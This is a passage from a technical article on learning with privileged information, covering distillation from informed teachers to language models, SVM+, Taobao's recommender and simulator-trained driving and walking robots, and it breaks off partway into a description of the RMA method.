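# Learning from privileged information: training a model with inputs it will not have when deployed

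## What privileged information is and why removing it leaves a gap

In machine learning, privileged information is any input that a training process can use but the finished model will not have. For example, a doctor's written report can help train a classifier that will later receive only the medical image, and a worked solution can help train a language model that will later receive only the problem. A simulator's full internal state, a user's true intent and a hidden instruction can also be privileged information.

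Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist set out the idea in 2009, and Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015) state it compactly in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*. Ordinary supervised learning trains on pairs (x, y), an input and its correct label. Learning with privileged information adds x⋆, extra information about the example, to make triplets (x, x⋆, y). In their example, x is the image of a biopsy, x⋆ is an oncologist's report on that image, and y records whether the tissue is cancerous. Once deployed, the classifier has only x. Lopez-Paz and colleagues doubt it would help to train a second model to predict the report from the image and feed that prediction to the classifier, since predicting a whole report is probably harder than deciding whether the tissue is cancerous.

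The teacher is the model, program or person that sees the privileged information and turns it into training signal. A teacher that writes training data is also called a generator. The student is the model that learns from this signal and does not receive the privileged information in tests or deployment. Distillation is training a student to match a teacher's outputs or output probabilities. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, and only the teacher's prompt contains the privileged information.

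### Where the information enters training

The most direct method is to train the student on examples the teacher produced with the privileged information. The teacher writes solutions, conversations or sequences of actions with the information in its input, the developers remove the information, and the student learns to reproduce what remains. This is off-policy training, because the student learns from outputs it did not generate.

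The teacher can also supply targets for the student's own work, which makes the training on-policy. The student writes an attempt without the privileged information. At each point in the attempt, the informed teacher gives its probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) compares the two approaches. One of its methods trains the student on traces that the informed teacher wrote, and the other samples from the student and penalises it for departing from the informed teacher.

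A third use is to score the student's output. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, describe a common score for language models, which is the log-probability of a token with the hint in the prompt minus its log-probability without the hint. A positive score means the hint made the token more likely. As they point out, this does not show that the token makes a correct answer more likely, and whether the two agree has to be tested by experiment.

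Finally, the information can go to a critic or a grader. A critic is a second model that predicts, during reinforcement learning, how well an episode will turn out. A grader scores the student's finished work. Either may see the hidden state or the right answer while the student sees neither. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) traces this arrangement in earlier work on "asymmetric" actor-critic methods. A grader's score does not show the student what an informed agent would have done instead.

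### The transfer gap and the net effect

Two numbers measure the results of such training. The transfer gap is the teacher's score with the privileged information minus the student's score without it. The net effect is the student's score minus that of a comparable model trained without privileged information. People often confuse the two, but a student can score far below its teacher and still score higher than the comparable model.

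Hossain and colleagues cut off a small language model's failed attempts at mathematics problems partway through and let the model continue from the same point. It reached the right answer in 77% of continuations with a reference solution in its prompt and 37% without one. When they used the model with the solution to train the model without it, the average score on three competition benchmarks rose from 37.10 to 40.15, a gain of about three points from a teacher with a forty-point advantage on the failed attempts. For a model of the same family with nearly five times as many parameters, the gain was 0.14 points, which is too small to distinguish from no gain in a single training run.

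Training with privileged information can also make a model worse overall. In *ViCuR*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models to answer questions about images, each taught by a copy of itself that could see the reference answer. After this training, the larger model's average score over seven benchmarks fell from 60.76 to 58.15, and its score on WeMath, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, fell from 55.33 to 43.62.

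### An ambiguous request

A small example shows how a perfect teacher can produce a poor student. Suppose users ask an assistant to "clean up" a spreadsheet. Of these users, 70% want the formatting fixed (intent A) and 30% want duplicate rows removed (intent B), but the request is worded the same either way. The assistant scores 1 for doing the task the user meant and 0 for doing the other. It can also ask which task the user meant and then do it, but it loses 0.10 for inconveniencing the user.

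The teacher receives the user's intent, so it always takes the right action and scores 1.00. The student receives only the request. If it exactly matches the teacher's average behavior, it fixes the formatting 70% of the time and removes rows 30% of the time, regardless of what the particular user wanted.

| Behaviour | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, which sees the intent | always right | 1.00 |
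| Ask first, then act | 1.00 − 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Always do A | 0.7 × 1 | 0.70 |
| Imitate the teacher on average | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.58 |

The transfer gap is 0.42. All of it is what Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call an imitation gap, a shortfall that arises because the teacher acts on facts the student cannot observe. Neither more data nor a larger student would close it. Learning from the teacher leaves the student 0.08 above a model that picks A or B by coin flip (0.50), but 0.12 below a model that has learned to do the more common thing.

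The student's best option is to ask a clarifying question. The teacher never needs to ask one, so its examples contain none, however many the student trains on.

Now give the same knowledge of intent to a grader instead. The student tries things, and the grader marks each result against what the user wanted. Over many requests, doing A earns 0.70 on average, doing B earns 0.30, and asking earns 0.90. A student that learns from these marks will come to ask, provided that it sometimes tries asking in the first place. (Training on records of what real users wanted raises further problems, which come later.)

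### Why imitation produces an average

The 70/30 student is no accident of the example. It follows from the loss function that most distillation uses, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and infinite when P gives some weight to an output that Q rules out. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. Forward KL puts the teacher first and the student second. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, this penalises the student for giving low probability to any output the teacher gives high probability, and minimising it amounts to ordinary supervised training on the teacher's outputs. Reverse KL puts the student first. It penalises the student for producing outputs that are unlikely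 under the teacher, and it ignores teacher outputs that the student never produces.

Write x for what the student sees, z for the hidden variable and y for the output. The teacher produces y with probability q(y|x,z) and the student with probability π(y|x). The student cannot tell one z from another, so its loss at x is an average over the values that z might take:

L = Σ_z p(z|x) KL( q(·|x,z) ‖ π(·|x) )

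Let q̄(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) q(y|x,z) be the teacher's behaviour averaged in the same way. Multiplying and dividing by q̄ inside the logarithm splits the loss in two:

L = Σ_z p(z|x) KL( q(·|x,z) ‖ q̄(·|x) ) + KL( q̄(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) )

Only the second term depends on the student, and it is zero exactly when π = q̄. So the best student under forward KL reproduces the teacher's average behaviour, weighted by p(z|x). Weihs and colleagues proved this for agents that imitate an expert, and Yang, Qin and colleagues derived the full identity for language models in *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026).

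The first term is the conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X = x), the amount that the teacher's output reveals about the hidden variable to somebody who already knows x. It does not contain π, so no amount of training reduces it. In the spreadsheet example the teacher's action reveals the intent completely, and the term equals the uncertainty of a 70/30 choice:

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

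This loss is a poor guide to the score. If the 70/30 student's chance of doing A rises to 0.99, its score increases from 0.58 to about 0.70, but its loss more than doubles, from 0.88 to 2.00 bits. The loss increases because the student now gives B a probability of only 0.01, and the teacher did B in 30% of cases.

Under reverse KL the same steps lead to a different average. The loss becomes

Σ_z p(z|x) KL( π(·|x) ‖ q(·|x,z) ) = KL( π(·|x) ‖ g(·|x) ) − log C

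where g(y|x) is the product over z of the terms q(y|x,z), each raised to the power p(z|x), and then divided by C so that the probabilities sum to one. This is a normalised geometric mean, and the best student copies it. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, prove both results for a student with several teachers. One teacher that sees z comes to the same thing, since it acts like a separate teacher for each value of z.

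A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. The spreadsheet teacher never does A when the intent is B, or B when the intent is A, so every possible student has infinite reverse KL and the best one is undefined. Real models rarely give an option a probability of exactly zero. If the teacher does the right thing with probability 0.99, the geometric mean does A with probability 0.86 and scores about 0.65. As the teacher's probability of doing the right thing approaches 1, the student approaches "always do A", which scores 0.70. Reverse KL therefore does better here, but it can let one teacher with little weight suppress a correct response. Di and colleagues give the case of an expert with 90% of the weight that picks the correct response with probability 0.99. If the remaining teacher's probability for that response approaches zero, so does the geometric mean, while the ordinary average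 stays at 0.89 or above.

Neither kind of average gives the student an action that the teacher never takes, so neither student asks.

In a long output, a student that has learned from the teacher's texts picks A or B with its first few words, then chooses which of the teacher's behaviours to continue based on what it has already written. Di and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating, in which the weights in the average shift towards whichever teacher best explains the text so far. After its initial guess, the student writes as if it had the missing information. This behaviour is called leakage. Yang and colleagues found a blatant form of it in a model whose teacher had seen worked solutions. The model cited "the reference solution" in the middle of its own answer, although its prompt contained no such document.

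### What the irreducible loss does to the score

The irreducible term counts missing bits regardless of their value, so it can be large even when the student lacks nothing useful. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a teacher whose hidden variable determines only which of two equally good phrasings it uses. The student can never predict the phrasing, so its loss stays above zero, but its answers are as good as the teacher's.

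Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, proved that a teacher can also succeed every time and still have nothing to pass on. Suppose the student must write ten binary digits that are all the same, and at present it picks each one at random, so it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher can see the student's finished attempt, and it always succeeds by copying the last digit of that attempt ten times. But at each step of the student's own attempt, that last digit is as likely to be 0 as 1. Averaged over what the student cannot see, the teacher therefore gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, as the student already does.

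Feng and colleagues also give a condition under which the averaged teacher still helps the student. For each action, the student's probability is subtracted from the averaged teacher's, and the difference is multiplied by the chance of success if the student takes that action and then carries on as before. If the sum of these products over all actions is positive, a small step towards the teacher helps. For the coin-flipping student in the spreadsheet example, the sum is 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.3 = +0.08, so the teacher improves it. The student that always does A is already better, and its sum is −0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = −0.12, so the same teacher makes it worse.

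### Recoverable information

The irreducible loss is zero when the teacher's output is independent of the hidden variable, given what the student sees. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) describes how this condition fails when two situations look identical to the student but different to the teacher, and the teacher acts differently in them. If such pairs occur with any frequency, the loss stays above zero.

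The condition can hold because the teacher's extra knowledge does not change what it does, or because x already determines z. In the second case the information is recoverable, a term that covers anything the student can infer from what it sees, remember from earlier, or find out while it works.

Tian and colleagues built their method on this idea. Their teacher received cues instead of the answer. Cues are short descriptions of the parts of an image that bear on the question. If the image and the question fully determine the cue, then the cue adds no information that the student lacks, and the irreducible loss is zero. In practice the cues may come from another model, so this holds only roughly. Students whose teachers were given cues averaged 1.19 and 1.24 points more than students whose teachers were given answers. This supports the idea less than it seems to, because the method also gave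 the student an extra module for gathering visual evidence, so the comparison changes two things at once. The larger student also scored lower after training (59.39) than before any training (60.76).

Worked solutions are harder to classify. Hossain and colleagues concede that an unlimited reasoner would in principle not need the solution to a mathematics problem, because the problem determines its answer. Yang and colleagues reply that a problem has many valid solutions and the student cannot derive the particular one its teacher saw, so that solution remains uncertain to the student. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that what the student can recover depends on its ability. This fits the measurements by Hossain and colleagues, in which the solution to a failed problem was worth 40 percentage points to the smallest model tested and only 17 to the next size up, which could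 work out more for itself. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, concludes from similar evidence that the more a piece of privileged information presupposes the solution, the greater the risk that the student memorises it instead of learning from it.

A model with memory can also recover hidden facts, as when a robot estimates how slippery the ground is from its last few steps. How well this works depends on how predictable the hidden facts are. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared copying an informed expert with plain reinforcement learning in simulated locomotion tasks, and found that the better choice depended on how randomly the hidden state changed.

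A student has difficulty learning to search for missing information from a teacher that already has it, because the teacher never demonstrates the search. Mammadov and colleagues illustrate this with an agent crossing a grid full of obstacles. The teacher sees every neighbouring cell, so it walks to the goal without turning to look around. The student sees only three cells in front of it and has to turn to see the others, which is equivalent to asking a user for missing information. Mammadov and colleagues address this by restricting the teacher during its own training to information the student could also obtain, so that the teacher has to learn to look around too.

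## Classifiers and recommenders trained with extra features

Vapnik and Vashist proposed learning with privileged information for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a few classes. In one of their examples, retold in Sharoni and Sabato's *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (2023), a hospital wants to predict before an operation how the patient will be doing three months later. Its records of past patients include measurements taken during and after surgery, which do not yet exist for a new patient.

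### SVM+: using the extra data to mark hard examples

Vapnik and Vashist's method, SVM+, modifies the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. An SVM computes a score ⟨w, x⟩ + b from the input x, and the sign of the score gives the class, +1 or −1. Since real classes overlap, each training example i gets an error allowance ξ_i, called its slack. Training minimises

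½‖w‖² + C Σ_i ξ_i, subject to y_i(⟨w, x_i⟩ + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

An example with zero slack lies on the correct side of the boundary, outside the margin. An example on the wrong side has a slack above 1. The constant C sets how heavily training penalizes slack.

In an ordinary SVM, every slack is a separate number that training is free to choose. SVM+ instead computes the slack from the privileged information, using a second linear function:

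ξ_i = ⟨w⋆, x⋆_i⟩ + b⋆

Training then fits both functions at once, with an added penalty (γ/2)‖w⋆‖² that keeps the second one simple. If the records show that a patient had a rare complication during surgery, the second function can give that patient a large slack, so the boundary does not have to fit an outcome that nobody could have predicted. After training, the developers discard w⋆ and b⋆ and deploy only the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ + b.

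Sharoni and Sabato cite a proof by Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2014) that an ordinary SVM with a suitable weight on each training example can reproduce any SVM+ solution. The extra data therefore affect only how much each example counts.

### The promise of faster learning

The case for SVM+ rests on how quickly a classifier's error falls as the number of training examples n grows. Lopez-Paz and colleagues summarise it with a standard bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

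true error ≤ training error + O( ((V − log δ) / n)^a )

Here V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is by the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way. The exponent a is 1/2 when the classes overlap and 1 when some classifier in the family makes no training errors. A learner at the 1/n rate may need only 1,000 examples to reach an accuracy that takes 1,000,000 at the 1/√n rate.

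If somebody supplied the correct slacks, an overlapping problem would become separable, and the fast rate would apply. No human teacher can state the slacks as numbers, but one might supply a description, x⋆, from which a program can estimate them. The program has to learn to do this from the same n examples, so the argument holds only if x⋆ is highly informative about the slacks and the function from x⋆ to the slacks is much simpler than the boundary.

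Even then, the extra data only help the student approach the best rule in its family with fewer training examples. They do not improve the best rule itself, because it still takes only x as input. The advantage should therefore shrink as the training set grows.

Sharoni and Sabato examined how simple the second function has to be. They studied privileged empirical risk minimisation (privileged ERM), a generalisation of SVM+ that Pechyony and Vapnik proposed in 2010. Ordinary ERM picks the rule with the fewest training errors. In the version Sharoni and Sabato analysed, privileged ERM picks two rules together: h predicts the label from x, and φ uses x⋆ to decide which examples to ignore. Ignoring an example costs as much as getting it wrong, so the algorithm minimises

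Σ_i max{ 1[h(x_i) ≠ y_i], 1[φ(x⋆_i) = 1] }

This total can never be lower than the number of errors that ordinary ERM makes, so privileged ERM can have a better guarantee only if it converges faster. Sharoni and Sabato proved that this requires the VC dimension of the family of φ to be at most about 2.25 times that of the family of h. They also disproved Pechyony and Vapnik's claim that the VC dimension of the combined problem is the sum of the two separate ones, by constructing two families of dimension d whose combination has dimension 3d.

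Their result is discouraging when the privileged information is richer than the ordinary input, such as a high-resolution version of a scan that the student will receive only at low resolution. But it compares worst-case guarantees for one algorithm, so a detailed scan could still help in a particular problem or with another method.

### Generalized distillation

Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed another method, generalized distillation, which works with any kind of classifier:

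1. Train a teacher f_t to predict y from x⋆ alone.
2. Compute the teacher's class probabilities for each training example, s_i = σ(f_t(x⋆_i)/T). These are called soft labels. The function σ turns scores into probabilities, and a higher temperature T makes them less extreme.
3. Train a student f_s on x alone to fit both the true labels and the soft labels, by minimising

(1/n) Σ_i [ (1 − λ) ℓ(y_i, σ(f_s(x_i))) + λ ℓ(s_i, σ(f_s(x_i))) ]

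Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which penalises giving low probability to the target. The imitation parameter λ ranges from 0, where training uses only the true labels, to 1, where it uses only the teacher's outputs.

They tested the method on four artificial problems with 50 input features and 200 training examples, setting λ and T to 1. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The last two columns give the transfer gap and net effect, calculated from their figures.

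| Privileged information | Teacher | Student | Trained without it | Transfer gap | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance to the true boundary, when labels are noisy | 96 | 95 | 88 | 1 | +7 |
| The input before noise was added | 90 | 70 | 68 | 20 | +2 |
| The three features that matter, the same for all examples | 98 | 97 | 89 | 1 | +8 |
| The three features that matter, different for each example | 96 | 56 | 55 | 40 | +1 |

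The method succeeded in the two problems where x determines x⋆, transferring almost all of the information in x⋆ to the student. In one, x⋆ is the distance to the boundary, which is a function of x. In the other, it is a fixed set of three features from x. In the remaining two problems, the student cannot reconstruct the teacher's input, because x does not determine the noise or which three features matter for a given example. The gains there were within the margin of error.

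The first problem, noisy labels, is common in practice. *Transfer and Marginalize* (2022) addresses it with information about the person who labelled each example, such as their identity, experience and the time they took. A network can use these features in training to account for unreliable labels, and the paper's method approximately averages over them at test time.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues also tested distillation on real images of handwritten digits, giving the teacher 28 × 28 pixels and the student 7 × 7. Distillation clearly improved the student's accuracy with 300 or 500 training examples, and the benefit diminished with more. This fits the prediction that extra information matters most when data are scarce. A richer privileged input can therefore help in practice, despite the limits on privileged ERM.

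In a test on small colour photographs, the student saw noisy versions and the teacher saw clean ones, and only 300 images had labels. Distilling on those 300 alone did not help. The student improved when the teacher also supplied soft labels for the rest of the 50,000 training images.

### Predicting purchases at Taobao

Online shops collect a lot of privileged information. They log whether a customer clicked on a product, how long the customer stayed on its page and whether they bought it. The shop has to choose which products to show before any of this happens.

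*Privileged Features Distillation at Taobao Recommendations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a system deployed at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. One model predicts whether a customer who clicks on a product will buy it. Its privileged features are the customer's actions after the click, such as time on the page, reading reviews and writing to the seller. Another model predicts clicks and has to score about 100,000 candidate products within milliseconds. Its privileged features, such as the customer's recent clicks in each product's category, are available then but take too long to use.

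Xu, Li and colleagues give their teacher the ordinary features as well as the privileged ones, unlike the teacher in generalized distillation. They use expensive products to explain why. Customers take longer to decide on these but seldom buy them, so a teacher given the time on the page but not the price will overestimate the chance of a sale.

The performance measure was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case (here a purchase or a click) above a randomly chosen negative one. The figures below come from 30 days of data for purchases and one day for clicks.

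| Teacher | Purchases: teacher | Purchases: student | Clicks: teacher | Clicks: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.9040 | – | 0.6625 |
| More complex model, ordinary features only | 0.9058 | 0.9052 | 0.6892 | 0.6704 |
| Privileged features only | 0.9651 | 0.8965 | 0.6687 | 0.6637 |
| All features | 0.9901 | 0.9084 | 0.6921 | 0.6712 |

For purchases, the teacher with only privileged features was far more accurate than any model without them, but its student did worse than a model trained without a teacher. The student's AUC fell from 0.9024 to 0.8613 as λ, the weight on imitation, rose from 0.1 to 0.9. With the all-features teacher, the student scored between 0.9081 and 0.9084 at every setting. The transfer gap was still about 0.082, and the net effect was 0.0044. Training the model to predict the privileged features as additional outputs did little, giving an AUC of 0.9045.

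In live tests, the all-features method raised Taobao's conversion metric by 2.3%. Clicks rose by 5.0% in a test whose teacher had both the privileged features and a more complex architecture, so the whole rise cannot be credited to privileged information. Offline, the complex teacher without privileged features produced most of the improvement in predicting clicks (0.0079, against 0.0087 with privileged features and a simple teacher).

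### Why an average can be the right thing to learn

A student trained on soft labels learns the teacher's average output for each x. This was a problem for the spreadsheet assistant, which had to choose an action, but the average can be what the user needs from a model that predicts probabilities. If the teacher sees both x and x⋆ and its probabilities are correct, averaging them over x⋆ gives the true probability of y given x.

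A teacher that is given only x⋆ may not help the student. Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* that in the extreme case, where x⋆ is independent of the regular features x, the teacher's predictions are pure noise to the student.

The advantage of a good teacher is that its soft labels are less noisy than the raw outcomes. Suppose that 10% of a group of clicks that look identical to the student end in a purchase. The outcomes are 0 or 1, with variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Now suppose that in 20% of these clicks the customer stays on the page for a long time and buys with probability 0.30, and otherwise buys with probability 0.05. The soft labels still average 0.10, but their variance is only

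0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² = 0.01

The student can therefore estimate the 10% equally well from a ninth as many clicks. This assumes that the teacher has learned its two probabilities accurately from other data, such as clicks on other products. If the teacher estimated them from this group of clicks alone, its soft labels would average to the observed purchase rate, and the student would gain nothing.

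The example also shows how a feature can be too informative. Suppose the purchase probability is 0.91 for the one click in ten that comes with a certain signal, and 0.01 for the rest. The average is still 0.10, but the variance of the soft labels is 0.073, almost as high as that of the raw outcomes. A feature that revealed the purchase with certainty would make the soft labels identical to the outcomes. At the other extreme, a feature that predicts nothing leaves the teacher with the same learning problem as the student.

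Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues found, both in experiments and in an analysis of linear models, that making a privileged feature more predictive first improved the student and then made it worse. They attribute the decline to the high variance of the teacher's predictions when the privileged feature is very predictive. A developer who chooses privileged features by how much they improve the teacher can therefore choose the wrong ones.

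### Whether the privileged information causes the gain

Distillation can improve a student even when the teacher has no extra inputs, because soft labels discourage overconfident predictions. A student that beats an ordinary model therefore may not have learned anything from the privileged information. The fairest comparison is with a student whose teacher was trained on only the ordinary features.

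Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues compared models trained with and without a teacher on three public search-ranking datasets, Yahoo, Istella and Web30k. They scored ranking quality from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant documents were nearer the top. Without a teacher, the model scored 0.517 on Yahoo, 0.402 on Istella and 0.241 on Web30k. A teacher with only the ordinary features raised the Yahoo score by 0.005 and left the other two unchanged. A teacher with all features raised the three scores by 0.049, 0.015 and 0.011, so nearly all of the improvement came from the privileged features. A teacher with only the privileged features raised the Yahoo score but lowered the Istella and Web30k scores by 0.022 and 0.036.

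This is good evidence that the effect is real, but the conditions were favourable. Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues created the privileged features by withholding those that correlated most strongly with the label. They also used the test data to choose the best point in each training run, which inflates the scores of all the methods. Positive labels were rare, and the researchers found that privileged features help more as positive labels become rarer. This may explain why Taobao gained from privileged features despite its enormous logs, since only about one click in 200 led to a purchase. Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which learning with privileged information succeeded or failed depending critically on preprocessing and on the split between training and validation data.

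The remaining gains can be small, as recent results from Meta show. Logs often lack some of the privileged features, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *HME-PFD*. During training, their student has an extra component made of several small networks, called experts, and the privileged features determine which expert handles each example. The deployed model omits this component. With two experts, the method reduced prediction error by 0.06% to 0.09% on one advertising task and by 0.25% to 0.42% on another, compared with a model that had no teacher. Xu, Zhang and colleagues consider such gains meaningful at Meta's scale.

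Most of this improvement seems to come from ordinary distillation with privileged features. On the first task, the best version of the new method had 0.04% less error than ordinary distillation, and the versions with two experts had slightly more error than ordinary distillation. With four experts, error was higher than with no teacher.

### Training teacher and student together

A teacher with weak or noisy extra features can also harm the student. This matters most when the teacher labels a large amount of data for the student, because the student then learns the teacher's mistakes. Shi, Hagrass and Klusowski (2026) address this by letting the student correct the teacher (*Coupled Training with Privileged Information and Unlabeled Data*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML).

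They assume n examples with labels and a larger number m without, all of which include the privileged features. The usual approach has two stages: train the teacher g on the labelled examples, then train the student f on the true labels and on g's predictions for the unlabelled examples. Shi and colleagues instead choose f and g together to minimise

Σ_labelled (y − f(x))² + Σ_unlabelled (g(x, x⋆) − f(x))² + c Σ_labelled (y − g(x, x⋆))²

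The first term fits the student to the true labels, the second penalises disagreement between the student and teacher on the unlabelled examples, and the third fits the teacher to the true labels. The algorithm alternates between updating f with g fixed and updating g with f fixed.

The constant c controls how much influence the privileged features have. When c is very large, the teacher has to fit the labels as closely as it can, and the method approaches the two-stage approach. When c is close to zero, the teacher's predictions can match the student's, and the method reduces to ordinary training on the labelled examples. The developers choose c by cross-validation, which means repeatedly holding back some of the labelled examples and testing on them.

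Let μ(x) be the best prediction from x alone and η(x, x⋆) the best prediction from both. Shi and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, and if the model families are rich enough, the student learns μ for any positive c, while the teacher settles on a mixture:

g = (m μ + n c η) / (m + n c)

For example, with 200 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples, c = 50 puts the teacher halfway between the two. The choice of c therefore affects how much noise reaches the student from a limited sample, but not the student's eventual target. At Taobao, Xu, Li and colleagues had deliberately kept the student from influencing the teacher, because that influence made the teacher less accurate. Shi and colleagues accept a less accurate teacher to get a better student.

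One test of the method used voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease to predict the severity of the disease. The student received basic voice measurements, and the teacher also received more complex ones that are reliable only in controlled recordings. With one division of the patients into training and test groups, the mean squared error was 77.34 for ordinary training, 83.32 for the two-stage approach and 72.60 for joint training. Joint training beat both alternatives in six of eight divisions.

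In Shi and colleagues' other test on real data, the models predicted which bank customers would open a term deposit. The privileged features included the length of the sales call. The researchers deliberately corrupted these features in the training data, so the test shows how well the methods handle noise, not how useful such features normally are. They used the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Joint training scored 0.0881, ordinary training 0.0893, generalized distillation 0.0907 and the two-stage approach 0.0928. Joint training beat ordinary training in 22 of 26 random splits of the data, though the average margin was small.

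SVM+ scored 0.1470. About 11% of the customers opened a deposit, so predicting 11% for everybody would have scored about 0.100. Support vector machines do not naturally produce probabilities, which may partly explain this poor result.

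## Robots trained by a teacher that sees the simulator's full state

A simulator has to compute the position of every object, the friction of the ground and the force on each of a robot's feet. A teacher trained in the simulator can therefore use these values as inputs, while a real robot has only its cameras and other sensors. Training a student to reproduce such a teacher's behaviour is common and has produced some of the clearest successes of privileged information. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, covers 113 papers that train or test a controller, and 23 of them use this method.

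### Learning by Cheating

In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to drive in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. The finished agent receives the image from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". It outputs waypoints, which are the next few places the car should go. A simple controller converts these into steering, throttle and braking.

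The teacher receives an exact map of the road, lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic-light colours instead of the camera image. It first learns to imitate about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. The student then learns to predict, from the camera image, the waypoints that the teacher chooses from the map.

Chen and colleagues argue that the teacher helps because a student that imitated the autopilot directly would have to solve two hard problems at once, learning to see and learning to act. The teacher only has to learn to act, because the map shows it what is around the car. Developers can also easily create extra training data for the teacher. They rotate and shift the map to place the car at an angle near the edge of its lane, then train the teacher to steer back.

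However, training in two stages did not help by itself. In an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, the student completed 20% of routes after imitating the autopilot directly and 16% after imitating the teacher on the same recorded drives. Chen and colleagues improved on this by letting the student drive during training and computing the teacher's waypoints wherever it ended up, including after its mistakes. This technique, called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), trained the student in situations that the recordings did not contain and raised its success rate to 64%. DAgger matters because small errors add up. Mammadov and colleagues cite a worst-case bound on the student's loss of reward that grows with the square of the time horizon.

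Chen and colleagues also computed the teacher's waypoints for every command at once, so the student could learn from a single image of a junction how to turn left, turn right and go straight. This raised the success rate to 96% without DAgger and 100% with it. The 20% figure understates what direct imitation can do, because that model was trained without the artificial steering errors that earlier systems used. The best of those systems scored 92% on the same task.

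A student could instead reconstruct the map from the image and use the reconstruction to drive. Chen and colleagues tried this, but it completed only 62% of the routes. Unfamiliar scenes caused errors in the reconstructed map, which made the driving network fail. In *Privileged to Predicted*, Özsüer, Akgün and Güney (2023) later found a related problem in CARLA, where networks that had learned to draw such maps from recorded drives did not generalise to situations encountered during reinforcement learning. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had similar doubts about predicting the oncologist's report.

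A harder benchmark, NoCrash, also counts serious collisions as failures. Chen and colleagues tested both teacher and student on it in an unfamiliar town, with these success rates in percent:

| Traffic | Familiar weather: teacher | Familiar weather: student | New weather: teacher | New weather: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Regular | 95 | 94 | 93 | 62 |
| Dense | 46 | 51 | 45 | 39 |

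The transfer gap is close to zero in familiar weather because the camera shows most of what the map shows. The student's lead in dense traffic is within the margin of error. The gap reaches 31 points in new weather, which does not affect the teacher because its map does not show weather. The student's image still contains most of the relevant facts, but the student has not learned to extract them in those conditions, so a transfer gap can arise even when the student's input lacks nothing important.

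### Inferring the ground from joint movements

A walking robot without a camera can use its recent leg movements to infer much of what the teacher sees. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal that uses only joint sensors and a sensor for the body's motion and orientation.

Besides the current sensor readings o_t, the teacher receives 71 privileged numbers, x_t. These include the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any outside force pushing the robot. One network compresses x_t into a code l̄_t, and another turns l̄_t and o_t into an action ā_t. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning.

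The student computes its own code, l_t, from H, the last 100 sensor readings, which cover two seconds. It minimises

L = (ā_t − a_t)² + (l̄_t − l_t)²

where a_t is the student's action. The first term trains it to act like the teacher, and the second trains it to infer what the teacher was told about the terrain. As in *Learning by Cheating*, the student controls the robot during training and the teacher supplies targets for the situations that result. Without the second term, students did about as well on slopes but worse on steps.

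Lee and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the privileged facts from the student's internal activity, to find out what the student had inferred. On a wet whiteboard, the network's friction estimate fell as soon as the robot's first foot slipped, and rose again about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground. When the researchers attached a 10 kg load, which the simulation had never included, the network detected a downward force.

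Tests with different memory lengths indicate that the student uses this history. A student that received only one past reading did about as well on slopes as one that received 100, but it failed more often on steps, especially when the hind legs reached them. With a longer memory, the robot lifted its hind feet higher after its front feet had reached the step.

A student network with a memory of 20 readings failed to learn to balance and walk by reinforcement learning without a teacher, but it learned to walk when it had one.

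The simulation contained only rigid ground, yet the real robots crossed mud, snow, rubble and running water. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore underground spaces, the controller drove two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure. But the controller senses terrain through past joint movements, so it can detect only ground that the robot has already touched. Lee and colleagues note that the robot will therefore walk off a cliff if an operator commands it to.

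### Estimating only what matters

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA* (short for Rapid Motor Adaptation), made the estimate of the hidden facts a separate component. Their privileged input e_t has 17 numbers, which describe the robot's load, the strength of its 12 motors, the friction and the height of the terrain. The method has three networks:

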